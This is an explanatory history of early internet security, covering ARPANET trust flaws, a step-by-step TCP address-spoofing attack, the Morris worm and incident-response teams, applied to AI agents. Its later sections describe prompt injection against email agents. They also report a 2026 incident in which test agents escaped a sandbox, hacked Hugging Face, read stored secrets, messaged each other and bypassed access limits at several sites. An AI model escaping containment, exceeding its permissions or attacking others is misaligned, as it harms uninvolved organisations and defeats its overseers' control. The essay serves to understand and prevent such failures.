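# How institutions formed around early internet insecurity, and what they teach about deploying AI agents

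## Why was the early internet deployed with weaknesses its builders knew about?

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a research network that the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) started in 1969. Engineers put both networks into use with security weaknesses that some of them had already described in print. Most of the institutions that now manage such weaknesses came later, including teams that respond to attacks, firewalls around private networks, and accepted procedures for reporting vulnerabilities (weaknesses that let someone make a system do what its owner does not allow). AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with limited human supervision, are now going into use in a similar condition. How useful the internet's history is as a guide to AI agents depends partly on what the internet's builders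 knew and why they went ahead.

### The network and the people on it

The ARPANET began as a way for researchers to share expensive computers. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's office for computer research, had three terminals in the room next door, each connected to a different distant computer with its own login procedure and commands. He proposed linking the computers. As *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, Hackers: Writing the History of the Internet* retells the story, his boss added a million dollars to the budget on the spot, and Taylor recruited a young computer scientist, Lawrence Roberts, to run the project.

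The computers attached to such a network, called hosts, exchange packets, small blocks of data that each carry a header with the addresses of the sender and the destination. During the 1970s ARPA paid for a set of shared rules, or protocols, to join the ARPANET to other networks, starting with one that ran over radio. The set is called TCP/IP after two of its protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets from one network to the next, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts them in order and resends any that go missing.

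The early users were mostly researchers, their students, and military staff and contractors. Alex McKenzie, who worked at BBN, the company that built the ARPANET's packet switches, told Xconomy that the people on the network were friendly and not trying to break anything (*What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, 2019). Nobody at ARPA or BBN in 1969 expected a worldwide commercial system. "We were building the prototype," McKenzie said. He and his colleagues assumed that somebody would later build another network and learn from their mistakes.

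In such a community it made sense for hosts to trust one another. If host S trusts host T, a person logged in on T can run commands on S without typing a password, because S relies on T to have verified the person's identity. This saves a lot of typing in a laboratory with a dozen machines, but it also gives the same access to anyone who can impersonate T.

### The warnings

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, described the general problem two years before the ARPANET carried its first message. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) examined each part of a shared computer with remote terminals. Eavesdroppers could tap the lines or pick up radiation from the circuits. An operator could replace the control program with a rigged one, a maintenance engineer could rewire the protections, and a clever user could alter the software without anyone noticing.

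Ware's most far-sighted point was that a network serving many companies or agencies may have no common authority over its users, an incomplete legal framework, and "perhaps not even a code of ethics". Users of a military system answer to one authority, so its designer can count on their discipline. Ware also wondered whether a foreign government might some day use professionals to attack the protections of a commercial network. He treated the level of protection as an engineering trade-off, in which outsiders spend on getting the information, and owners on protecting it, according to what it is worth to them.

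The next warning came from ARPA itself. In 1967 the Pentagon asked ARPA's director for a task force on protecting classified information in shared computers, and the job went to Taylor's office. Ware chaired the task force, and Roberts sat on its steering group and technical panel. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a closed system, with cleared users, guarded terminals and protected lines, but not an open one, where uncleared users worked at unguarded terminals over ordinary lines. The task force thought it unwise to put sensitive information in an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of disclosure.

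This advice was about computers that held secrets, so it does not amount to a prediction about a research network. Few people could read it at first. The Pentagon classified the report as Confidential, though the task force conceded that it contained nothing beyond what "a well stocked technical library" would hold, and RAND republished it only in 1979, as Ware (2000) recalled in a note on *Security Controls for Computer Systems*. But Roberts, who was running the ARPANET project, did not need to wait until 1979 to read it.

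The same task force, whose members knew the weaknesses best, also asked the Pentagon to relax its rules. Security directives then prohibited running resource-sharing systems, and the task force wanted military centres and contractors to run them under interim standards so that they could gain experience and try out solutions.

By the end of 1973 the trouble had started. Bob Metcalfe, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, circulated a one-page memo in the Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered series in which the network's engineers published proposals and, later, standards. Metcalfe (1973), in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, gave three reasons why the ARPANET was open to intruders:

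- Sites accustomed to locked computer rooms had not secured their machines against remote use, and many people chose passwords such as their own first name.
- The TIPs, machines that let people dial in to the network by telephone, asked for no identification, and their phone numbers circulated freely.
- Some users still enjoyed the challenge of breaking into a system, although everyone knew it was easy.

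In the preceding weeks, someone had crashed at least two major hosts under suspicious circumstances, and two Los Angeles high school students had obtained the privileged password for a third.

### One weakness, step by step

In 1989, *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, by Steven Bellovin of AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave the fullest public account of the protocols' own weaknesses. Much of it concerns trust between hosts. A widely used family of programs from the University of California, Berkeley let a host accept commands from a trusted machine without a password. The host recognised that machine by the sender's address in the packet header, which the sender could falsify.

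The obstacle for an attacker is the way TCP opens a connection. The client sends a request. The server answers with a starting number of its own, and the client has to acknowledge that number before any data can flow. Since the server sends its answer to the address in the header, an impostor elsewhere on the network should never learn the number. The attack gets around this as follows:

1. The attacker's machine, X, opens an ordinary connection to the server, S, and notes the starting number that S uses.
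2. X sends S a second request, this time with the address of the trusted host, T, in the sender field.
3. S sends its answer to T. X does not receive it but can calculate the number inside, because the Berkeley software raised its counter by a fixed amount every second and by half that amount for each new connection.
4. X acknowledges the calculated number, again under T's address, and S treats the connection as T's.
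5. X sends a command, and S carries it out.

T would normally reset the connection, because it receives a reply to a request it never sent. To prevent this, the attacker floods T with requests or waits until T is down for maintenance.

Robert T. Morris had described the attack in a Bell Labs report of February 1985, as Bellovin explained in a later posting on *ip spoofing*. Making the counter run faster would not have helped much. The TCP specification called for about 250,000 steps a second. Bellovin's *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, which reprints the 1989 paper with commentary from about fifteen years later, shows why this was too weak. If the attacker can predict the network's delay to within ten milliseconds, only 2,500 candidate numbers remain. At five seconds a try, the attacker has a reasonable chance of succeeding in about two hours and is nearly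 certain to succeed within a day.

Berkeley's own manuals had always stated that this authentication was very weak. Bellovin's commentary also corrects the 1989 paper on who was at fault. No official internet standard had endorsed trust by address, and TCP's designers had never promised that its sequence numbers would be hard to guess. Berkeley's programmers had relied on that property anyway, and other vendors then adopted Berkeley's programs as a de facto standard.

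### Why they went ahead

*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988), by David Clark of MIT, one of the internet's principal architects, sets out the priorities behind the design. The main goal was to connect existing networks. Seven others followed, in order of importance. The internet should keep communication going despite the loss of networks or gateways (the machines that pass packets between networks), support several types of service, accommodate many kinds of network, let different organisations manage their own parts, be cost-effective, make it easy to attach a host, and make it possible to account for the resources used. Clark stressed that a different order would have produced an entirely different network.

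The list of goals does not include security, and the top goal made security harder to add. Connections had to survive the loss of a gateway, so the designers kept all information about each connection in the hosts at either end. The gateways therefore had nothing to check a host's behaviour against. In a later edition with commentary, Clark (2013) called this a contradiction in the architecture, which had to trust hosts but had no way to deal with ones that misbehaved. Clark wrote that the designers had anticipated the problem but "clearly had no view as to how to think about it".

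Clark's 1988 paper explains that these weaknesses seemed tolerable because the first experiments involved a limited number of host implementations, which the experimenters could control. The designers accepted the risk on that condition, which stopped holding as the network grew. Around 2008, Clark listed new requirements for a future internet and put security first.

The expense and difficulty of encryption also mattered. Bellovin's 1989 paper recommended encryption against most of the attacks it described, but conceded that encryption devices were "expensive, often slow, hard to administer, and uncommon in the civilian sector". These drawbacks are a good explanation for why ordinary traffic travelled unencrypted, but they don't account well for the guessable starting numbers. A host needs only one new starting number per connection, and Bellovin cited a report that software on a slow machine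 could do the necessary encryption in 2.3 milliseconds.

US policy also discouraged built-in encryption. The government restricted the export of cryptography while letting internet technology spread fairly freely. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (2026), a thread on the Internet-history mailing list with Barbara Denny and other veterans of the network, Greg Skinner suggested that the internet might not have become what it is if it had been controlled as tightly as cryptography. If so, a design that depended on encryption would have been hard to export. The National Security Agency (NSA) did quietly help secure civilian communications, but *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (Landau, 2014) places that work after the export-control disputes of the late 1990s.

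Another reason was the difficulty of getting the network to work at all. The journalist Fred Kaplan told Knowledge at Wharton about a conversation with a former head of ARPA, who remembered showing Ware's paper to the ARPANET team. "Don't saddle us with a security requirement," they answered, and compared it to telling the Wright brothers that their first plane had to carry 20 passengers for 50 miles. This is one man's recollection from decades later, reported second-hand, and its wording is suspiciously neat. But it is consistent with Clark's list and with the fact that Roberts, a member of Ware's task force, went on building an open network.

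### Was security forgotten?

In the popular account, the internet's founders never imagined that users would attack one another. *A Flaw in the Design* (Timberg, 2015), a Washington Post article, gives roughly this account, and Xconomy likewise finds ample evidence that security was never a high priority for the internet's pioneers. By contrast, *Cybersecurity governance* (Fidler, 2017) draws on interviews with ARPANET practitioners to challenge the usual distinction between networks and security.

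A fair amount of evidence supports Fidler. ARPA sponsored Multics, a shared operating system whose designers presented *A brief description of privacy measures in the Multics operating system* (1967) at the conference where Ware spoke. In January 1972 computer scientists at a seminar in Colorado debated whether the network should have a feature that Xconomy likens to built-in caller ID. Around 1973 BBN developed an encryption device for packet networks, the private line interface, which is the subject of *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017). In the 1980s the cryptologist Ruth Nelson led a team in an initiative to secure public internet infrastructure. *The Untold History of the First Cyber Moonshot* (Warner and Rutkowski, 2019) describes the initiative as major and almost unknown.

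Most of the security protections that reached daily use served defence and intelligence users. By 1989 the US military's Defense Data Network encrypted its main lines even for unclassified traffic, according to Bellovin. A contributor to the same Internet-history thread recalled that a team of testers attacked Multics in the 1970s, and that the NSA then used a repaired, carefully configured copy as the guarded link between a military network and the open internet.

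Civilian practice lagged well behind. Brian Carpenter, who worked at the physics laboratory CERN, recalled in the 2026 thread that CERN saw elementary attacks from about 1986 and appointed its first network security person in about 1988. RFCs began to routinely include a security section around 1989, but most of these sections were weak for years, and many authors wrote only one sentence, saying that the memo did not discuss security. Ware's trade-off explains quite well why organisations with secrets paid for protection while universities, which had files to share, mostly did not.

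### Unseen, accepted and passed on

Accounts of the period tend to run together three situations that deserve different judgements.

The builders missed some risks and misjudged others. McKenzie's colleagues did not foresee the scale of what they were starting. Bellovin had heard that analysts doing classified work studied attacks on TCP's sequence numbers and decided the attacks were not feasible. It is hard to blame anyone for not acting on a danger that specialists had dismissed.

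The builders knowingly accepted other risks for themselves. People who kept their research sites on the ARPANET after Metcalfe's memo knew roughly what could happen to their own machines, but they valued the connection more. People could reasonably prefer imperfect security to none, and the argument was still going in April 1989, when Kent England of Boston University, in an exchange with Bellovin on *IP based authentication of hosts*, complained that dismissing any security short of total security was "a way to do nothing".

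Accepting a risk yourself is different from passing it on to others, who bear the losses without having made the decision. The dial-in machines required no credentials from callers, so every host on the network had to deal with whoever connected through them. Berkeley's programmers put their warning in the manual, but once other vendors had copied the programs, companies that bought workstations got the trust rule too, probably without anyone there considering the risk. Ware's trade-off doesn't prevent this, because an owner who spends on security only what the information is worth to them ignores everyone else's losses.

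A weakness can move between these categories without any change in the code. Trusting a computer based on its network address was a reasonable tradeoff among colleagues in one building. As strangers joined the network, the practice became a problem for other people, but there was never a date on which anyone had to decide again whether to keep it.

### The same question for AI agents

"AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a system that uses external tools to work towards a user's goals. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a think-tank paper with funding from Microsoft, adds that agents plan, act and correct themselves over many steps. Current agents browse the web, write and run code, and handle email.

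The best-known weakness of AI agents is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it and the agent follows that text as an instruction. This can happen because the program around the language model combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as emails, web pages and tool output, into one long text. The model generates its next action from all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts priority, but instructions and data still arrive through the same channel. The priority is a learned tendency, which well-made text can sometimes overcome.

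The Frontier Model Forum uses an email agent as its example. A stranger sends the user a message with hidden instructions to collect sensitive emails and forward them to the stranger. When the user later asks for something like a summary of the inbox, the agent fetches the messages, and the hidden instructions enter the model's input next to the user's request. The model may then produce a command to forward the emails, which the surrounding software executes with the user's permissions.

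This attack is fairly similar to Bellovin's. In both, an outsider sends content that the system should not trust, and the system acts on it with an insider's rights. Bellovin could point to cryptographic authentication as a repair, since it proves who sent a packet. That repair is not enough here, because a model can still treat a sentence in an email as an order even when the sender's identity is proven.

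Developers say openly that prompt injection remains a problem even as they ship AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum describes research on prompt injection as "still maturing" and advises against relying on detection alone. It says the deployment of agents is "advancing rapidly as security solutions strive to keep pace". Tang and Saadé call the risks immediate rather than hypothetical, and say the main danger is that people will keep trusting agents while systemic risks go unaddressed.

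Developers have knowingly accepted this weakness, for a reason the ARPANET team would recognise. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the outside services an agent reads from and acts through make it useful for real work, but are also a significant portion of what an attacker can reach. Part of the risk also falls on others. The Forum calls agent security a responsibility that developers share with deployers, toolmakers and users, and notes that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted. It admits that some users will approve a confirmation request without reading it. The people who wrote the emails in a user's inbox also bear some of the risk, but they are not asked to approve anything.

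The ARPANET's builders had one excuse that developers of AI agents lack. Their network began with a small number of sites and users who mostly knew one another, and strangers didn't arrive in large numbers for some years. From its first day, an email agent takes in text from anyone who has its user's address.

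## How did the 1988 Morris worm lead to organised incident response?

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It was the first program to disable a large part of the internet. Morris was an insider who had written the 1985 Bell Labs report on guessing TCP's starting numbers. According to *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history of incident response, he had intended a harmless experiment. Most sites were clean again after two days. Within two weeks, the US government had found a sponsor and a host for an incident response team, a standing group that receives reports of security incidents, coordinates the people affected and publishes advice.

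### Four ways in

By the end of 1988 the internet joined more than 500 networks. It had about 60,000 computers, up from about 200 in 1982, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), an investigation by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The worm could run on two makes of computer, the VAX and the Sun-3, if they used software derived from Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. It had four ways of getting in:

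- Sendmail, the program that routes and delivers mail, had a debugging feature that let a distant machine send it a program to run. The worm turned the feature on and sent itself.
- Fingerd, which gives out public details about users such as a full name or telephone extension, did not check the length of the requests it received. An overlong request spilled into a part of memory where the computer would run it as instructions.
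- The worm guessed passwords, then used the accounts it had opened to reach other machines. Guessing was easy. In an earlier study of more than 100 password files, researchers had guessed up to 30 per cent of the passwords from the account name and a couple of variations.
- Where computers trusted one another, the worm needed no password at all. Once it had one machine on a local network, it spread quickly to the rest.

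The last two required no programming mistake. Metcalfe had complained about weak passwords in 1973, and trust between hosts worked as its designers intended.

The worm did its harm by copying itself repeatedly; it did not delete files or steal data. The copies used up processing time and storage until infected machines could do little else and stopped passing on other people's messages.

### The first two days

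Researchers at Cornell noticed a strange program on their computers at about 5 p.m. on the Wednesday, according to *Computer Security*, a magazine retrospective in Communications of the ACM. By 9 p.m. a dozen more universities and laboratories had it, and by early Thursday morning it had reached MIT, Berkeley, Purdue, NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, among many others.

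Many sites disconnected themselves and left only one or two machines on the network to study the worm. This protected the sites but also cut them off from news of a cure. A warning sent from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. People fell back on telephones and fax machines.

Groups at MIT, Berkeley and the University of Utah analysed the worm to find out what it did. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, computer scientists at DARPA, gathered their findings, helped to check the fixes and passed them on. Berkeley released a patch for sendmail on Thursday morning and had patches for both vulnerable programs by late that night. By Friday evening most sites had removed the worm.

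The response to the worm depended on people knowing whom to trust. Slayton and Clarke describe researchers wondering whether a patch was really another virus, and whether the person on the phone was really at MIT. The researchers concluded that "the 'old boy' network worked", and it did for its members, but sites outside it fared worse. Los Alamos, the other big weapons laboratory, had no Unix expert on site, received conflicting fixes and struggled to tell which were reliable. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected their computers.

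### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

The press reported that the worm had infected about 6,000 computers, which would be a tenth of the internet. GAO found that this figure reportedly began as an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the machines at MIT. Somebody then applied the same percentage to the whole internet.

There is no good reason to think MIT was typical, since other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who queried users over the internet estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 computers were infected, or roughly 2 to 5 per cent. This is probably nearer the truth, but it is also an estimate, based only on the users who replied. The same researcher put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower figure can't be right, because Ames and Livermore alone estimated combined losses of $172,500.

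The safest estimate is that the worm infected between one thousand and several thousand machines. Nobody could give a more precise figure because no organisation was responsible for collecting the numbers.

### A handshake agreement

On 8 November the NSA's computer security centre held a post-mortem with more than 75 researchers and administrators. They concluded that university experts had done most of the work and that government staff had played a small part. In the magazine account, Scherlis and Squires led the response, which is compatible with this conclusion if leading meant coordinating. The worst problems had been organisational. Users who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and nobody had a plan for such an emergency. Several major sites called for a central place to collect reports and send out solutions.

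Scherlis and Squires had reached the same view. Six days after the worm, they sent the head of DARPA a confidential memo proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team" with staff on duty around the clock. DARPA set up the team on 14 November as the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT, later the CERT Coordination Center or CERT/CC). It was based at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. DARPA and the institute had only a handshake agreement. The Pentagon announced the team on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the first week, its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time.

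CERT took its first phone call 34 days after the worm, which seems unusually fast for a public institution. This was probably partly because DARPA sponsored the network and could pay for the team itself, so it did not need a new law or agreement among 500 networks. The drawback of this speed was that CERT had "no authority", as GAO noted. It could recommend a fix, but it could not make a software company write one or a university install it.

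### Slow vendors and missing patches

GAO noted in 1989 that, more than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for sendmail and fingerd. Some vendors held repairs back for the next version of their software, which could take six to nine months.

Vendors said that patches were hard to produce and distribute. One large company sold computers of three or four designs, each with several versions of Unix, so a single vulnerability could require about a dozen patches. Staff had to check that each patch didn't introduce a new problem. The company did not always know who its customers were, because some had bought through contractors, and sending a patch to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

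Customers were no more reliable. Their system managers were often researchers doing the job part-time, and some sites didn't know who their system managers were. A second set of break-ins, in November and December 1988, exposed both problems. Intruders used a vulnerability in FTPD, a file-transfer program, which Berkeley had patched in October. Staff at Mitre, a research contractor, had installed the patch on many machines, but the intruders got in through one they had missed. Livermore had patched its Berkeley machines, but the vendor of its other computers had not produced a patch, and Livermore lacked the source code to write its own. Of the two, only Mitre could have acted on a warning from a response team. The worms of 2001 to 2003 later spread through unpatched machines on a much larger scale.

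GAO recommended that a group of federal agencies act as a "focal point" for security across the internet. Its work would include addressing the need for a policy on software fixes on behalf of half a million users. Scherlis thought a single team was the wrong model. "Nobody would trust that team sufficiently," he told Communications of the ACM. DARPA had planned from the start for CERT to be one of many teams. A central body might have pushed vendors harder, but a response team only learns about incidents if victims are willing to call it.

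### From a phone call to an advisory

The work of a response team is fairly unglamorous. Carnegie Mellon University's *Creating and Managing CSIRTs* (2004), a course for managers of such teams, covers running a hotline, sorting the reports, coordinating the response and protecting the team's data. At CERT/CC a report went through roughly these stages:

1. **Intake.** Someone telephones or sends an email, and the person on shift writes down what happened. In the early days this person was often not a security expert. One was an electrical engineer who happened to be working for Pethia. Another, Georgia Killcrece, was Pethia's administrative assistant, and later became a leader in helping other teams get started.
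2. **Triage.** Staff judge how urgent the report is and find someone with the right technical knowledge. By mid-1989 CERT had more than 100 outside specialists on call.
3. **Analysis.** The specialists work out which vulnerability the attacker used and which systems have it.
4. **Coordination.** The team contacts the software's maker, other sites at risk and, where an attack crosses borders, teams abroad.
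5. **Advisory.** The team publishes a notice that tells administrators which systems are vulnerable and what to do. (How long it should wait for the maker's patch became a long dispute of its own.)

A case from 1991 illustrates the fourth stage. NASA noticed that two hackers in Denmark were trying to get into its computers and told CERT/CC and the computing centre that ran the Danish academic network. With help from CERT/CC and the Danish police, the centre identified and caught the hackers. That summer the network formed its own response team.

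Every stage involves somebody handing over information that could hurt them. A site that reports a break-in admits its own weakness. A team that describes an unpatched vulnerability to another team has to trust them not to misuse or leak it. Once the encryption program PGP became widely available in the early 1990s, teams could keep their messages secret and verify who had sent them, but encryption could not ensure that the recipient was competent or discreet.

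### Many teams, and the trouble with trust

Other agencies copied CERT almost at once. The Department of Energy began setting up its Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC) at Livermore in February 1989. The department had more than 100,000 computers at over 70 sites, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The Defense Communications Agency started another team for users of the military's unclassified network.

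The growing number of teams then needed a way to work together. In October 1989 a worm called WANK, for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", spread through computers on DECnet, a separate type of network. Scientists at different sites analysed it independently, and small errors in their analyses hid the fact that they were all studying the same worm. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a "CERT System" to share information. Nine of the eleven members were US government agencies. In 1992 the group took a name less associated with the US, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), though FIRST dates its founding to 1990.

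FIRST had a formal procedure for deciding which teams to trust, but its members still relied on whom they knew. A new team needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from two-thirds of the steering committee, and it had to explain whom it served and how it would communicate securely. Germany's academic team joined after its co-founder met Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC at a conference in Amsterdam and again in St Louis a month later, and Fraser vouched for the team. When European teams set up a two-day training course, participants asked for more time to get to know one another, so the organisers added a social event on the Friday night.

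This worked less well as the membership grew. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, including 42 American and 23 commercial teams. Its planners worried that companies would withhold information because of competition or customer contracts, but Slayton and Clarke find that these worries faded as people moved between academic, government and private teams. In Europe, a central service called EuroCERT ran from 1997 to 1999 and closed after some national teams objected that it was too top-down and competed with them. Its replacement, Trusted Introducer, only checked teams' credentials and had accredited 48 teams by 2006.

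The teams also tried to exchange incident data automatically, using a standard format called IODEF. It ended up with so many options that Don Stikvoort, a founder of the Dutch academic team, said he could "define my mother-in-law using IODEF". Two teams could use it only after agreeing in detail on how to fill it in, and teams made these agreements with partners they already trusted.

Companies in the same industry had a different reason to be wary of one another, since warning competitors about an attack could mean revealing their own break-in. In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive that encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The financial industry opened the first in 1999. Members tell the centre about attacks and it warns the others, often without naming the victim.

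### National teams

CERT/CC had a practical reason to help other countries, since hackers abroad were attacking American networks. In 1992 hackers used computers at three Australian universities to reach government sites in the US and Europe. NASA was subsidising Australia's network connection, and the universities could have lost that funding. The Australian government turned down their request to fund a response team, but the universities started one anyway in March 1993 with little money, and it soon became the national team. Korea's government created its team in 1996, while Japan's grew out of a group of network engineers.

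The results were patchy. South American teams joined FIRST only in 2002 and African teams in 2010. But some teams in the network cooperated despite tensions between their countries. Nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese sites, yet response teams from all three countries took part in a joint drill in 2004, a year before their governments formally agreed that the teams should cooperate.

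In 1991 the National Research Council pointed out that no team had yet faced an emergency as large as the 1988 worm. Melissa, a virus that spread around the world faster than any before it, provided a good test on 26 March 1999. CERT/CC took calls from countries including Sweden, Singapore and Qatar, whereas in 1988 there had been nobody to call. Teams elsewhere republished its advisory, in Japan's case in translation. But FIRST needed almost four days to collect its members' reports and work out what was happening, and one participant recalled that "most of the global map was blank".

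### What voluntary reporting could not do

By the time of the magazine retrospective, FIRST had 313 teams in 68 countries. The original team had grown to 250 people with a $70 million budget, and it has since added a group for AI systems. The model spread because it was easy to copy and didn't require anyone to give up power. It also left the underlying network unchanged. Slayton and Clarke argue that by the late 1980s the internet's trust-based protocols were too embedded to revise easily, and that response teams emerged to keep an insecure system running.

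The workload also kept growing. Pethia told Communications of the ACM that tens of thousands of virus variants were appearing every day. He called the job of understanding and blocking them "overwhelming", even though several agencies shared it and software did part of the analysis.

A more basic weakness was that most victims could choose whether to report attacks, so the US government knew about only some of the attacks on companies that run the country's pipelines, hospitals and power grid. Two incidents drew attention to this problem. In 2020 investigators discovered that spies had entered government and corporate networks through a software update from the company SolarWinds, and in 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which SC Media's *CISA to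 finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes as a move from voluntary to mandatory reporting.

The law left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its rule, proposed in April 2024, would give critical infrastructure organisations 72 hours to report a serious incident, from when they reasonably believe it happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Many commenters wanted the rule to cover less and to fit better with other federal reporting rules. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

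Some of the delay was spent reducing duplication. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). But more reports will help only if CISA has the staff to read them, and in September 2026 it still had hundreds of critical vacancies, which it expected to fill soon (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026).

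CERT took its first call 34 days after the Morris worm. Thirty-eight years later, most American companies that run critical infrastructure still have no duty to report incidents to CISA. On 7 December 2026, the White House told regulators to look for ways to encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

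## Who responds when an AI agent causes an incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody had instructed the agents to attack another company. OpenAI had given them a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find software vulnerabilities and write working exploits for them. The agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment in which OpenAI ran the test, and attacked Hugging Face because its servers might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

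The people who found the Morris worm in 1988 did not know whom to tell. Hugging Face had a similar problem for about a week because it did not know whose AI agents were involved.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server, such as requests for missing files. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and around then an internal team saw an agent both leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

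Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day, responders found signs of an intruder with administrator control. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, on 6 July, reported a vulnerability to the company that makes the server software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says the leaders in charge of incident response had not realized that the agents were communicating. The June decision is fairly easy to understand, since alerts about hacking are expected during a hacking test. The activity in May is harder to excuse because at least some of those agents had ordinary tasks,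 such as completing a spreadsheet.

### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate real signals from noise. Staff closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, that the company did not know which model the system used, and that it had informed law enforcement.

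On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. Neither company knew at the time that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and concerned odd activity on its internal systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the keys to OpenAI's security tools.

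The next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stashed on another company's service, and called Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up, and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. The two companies realised only then that they were investigating the same incident.

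OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day later (OpenAI, 2026). By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the work, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

OpenAI took a long time to discover the incident but disclosed it quickly once it had. The two companies made the connection because OpenAI happened to find the credentials and call. No outside body was comparing reports from victims with reports from developers.

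### More than 100 notices

The July announcement named one victim. In an update a week later, OpenAI added that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. OpenAI presented some of its findings at a security conference on 5 August and published the technical report on 26 August. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the warnings in May and June.

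On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of records for more, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

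TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't establish whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice does not mean that agents hacked the recipient. In one of the more serious cases, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got round access restrictions on Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June. The Australian authorities heard about it in September.

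Outsiders found some of the cases by reading public logs. Researchers from Transluce, which studies the behaviour of AI models, and the security company Corridor looked at urlquery.net, a service for scanning suspicious web addresses. Agents had been using it to get round limits on their internet access since at least 6 March. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three occasions when agents tried to hack a site after failing to get its data by ordinary means. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers linked the attempts on the last two to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, although the public logs are incomplete.

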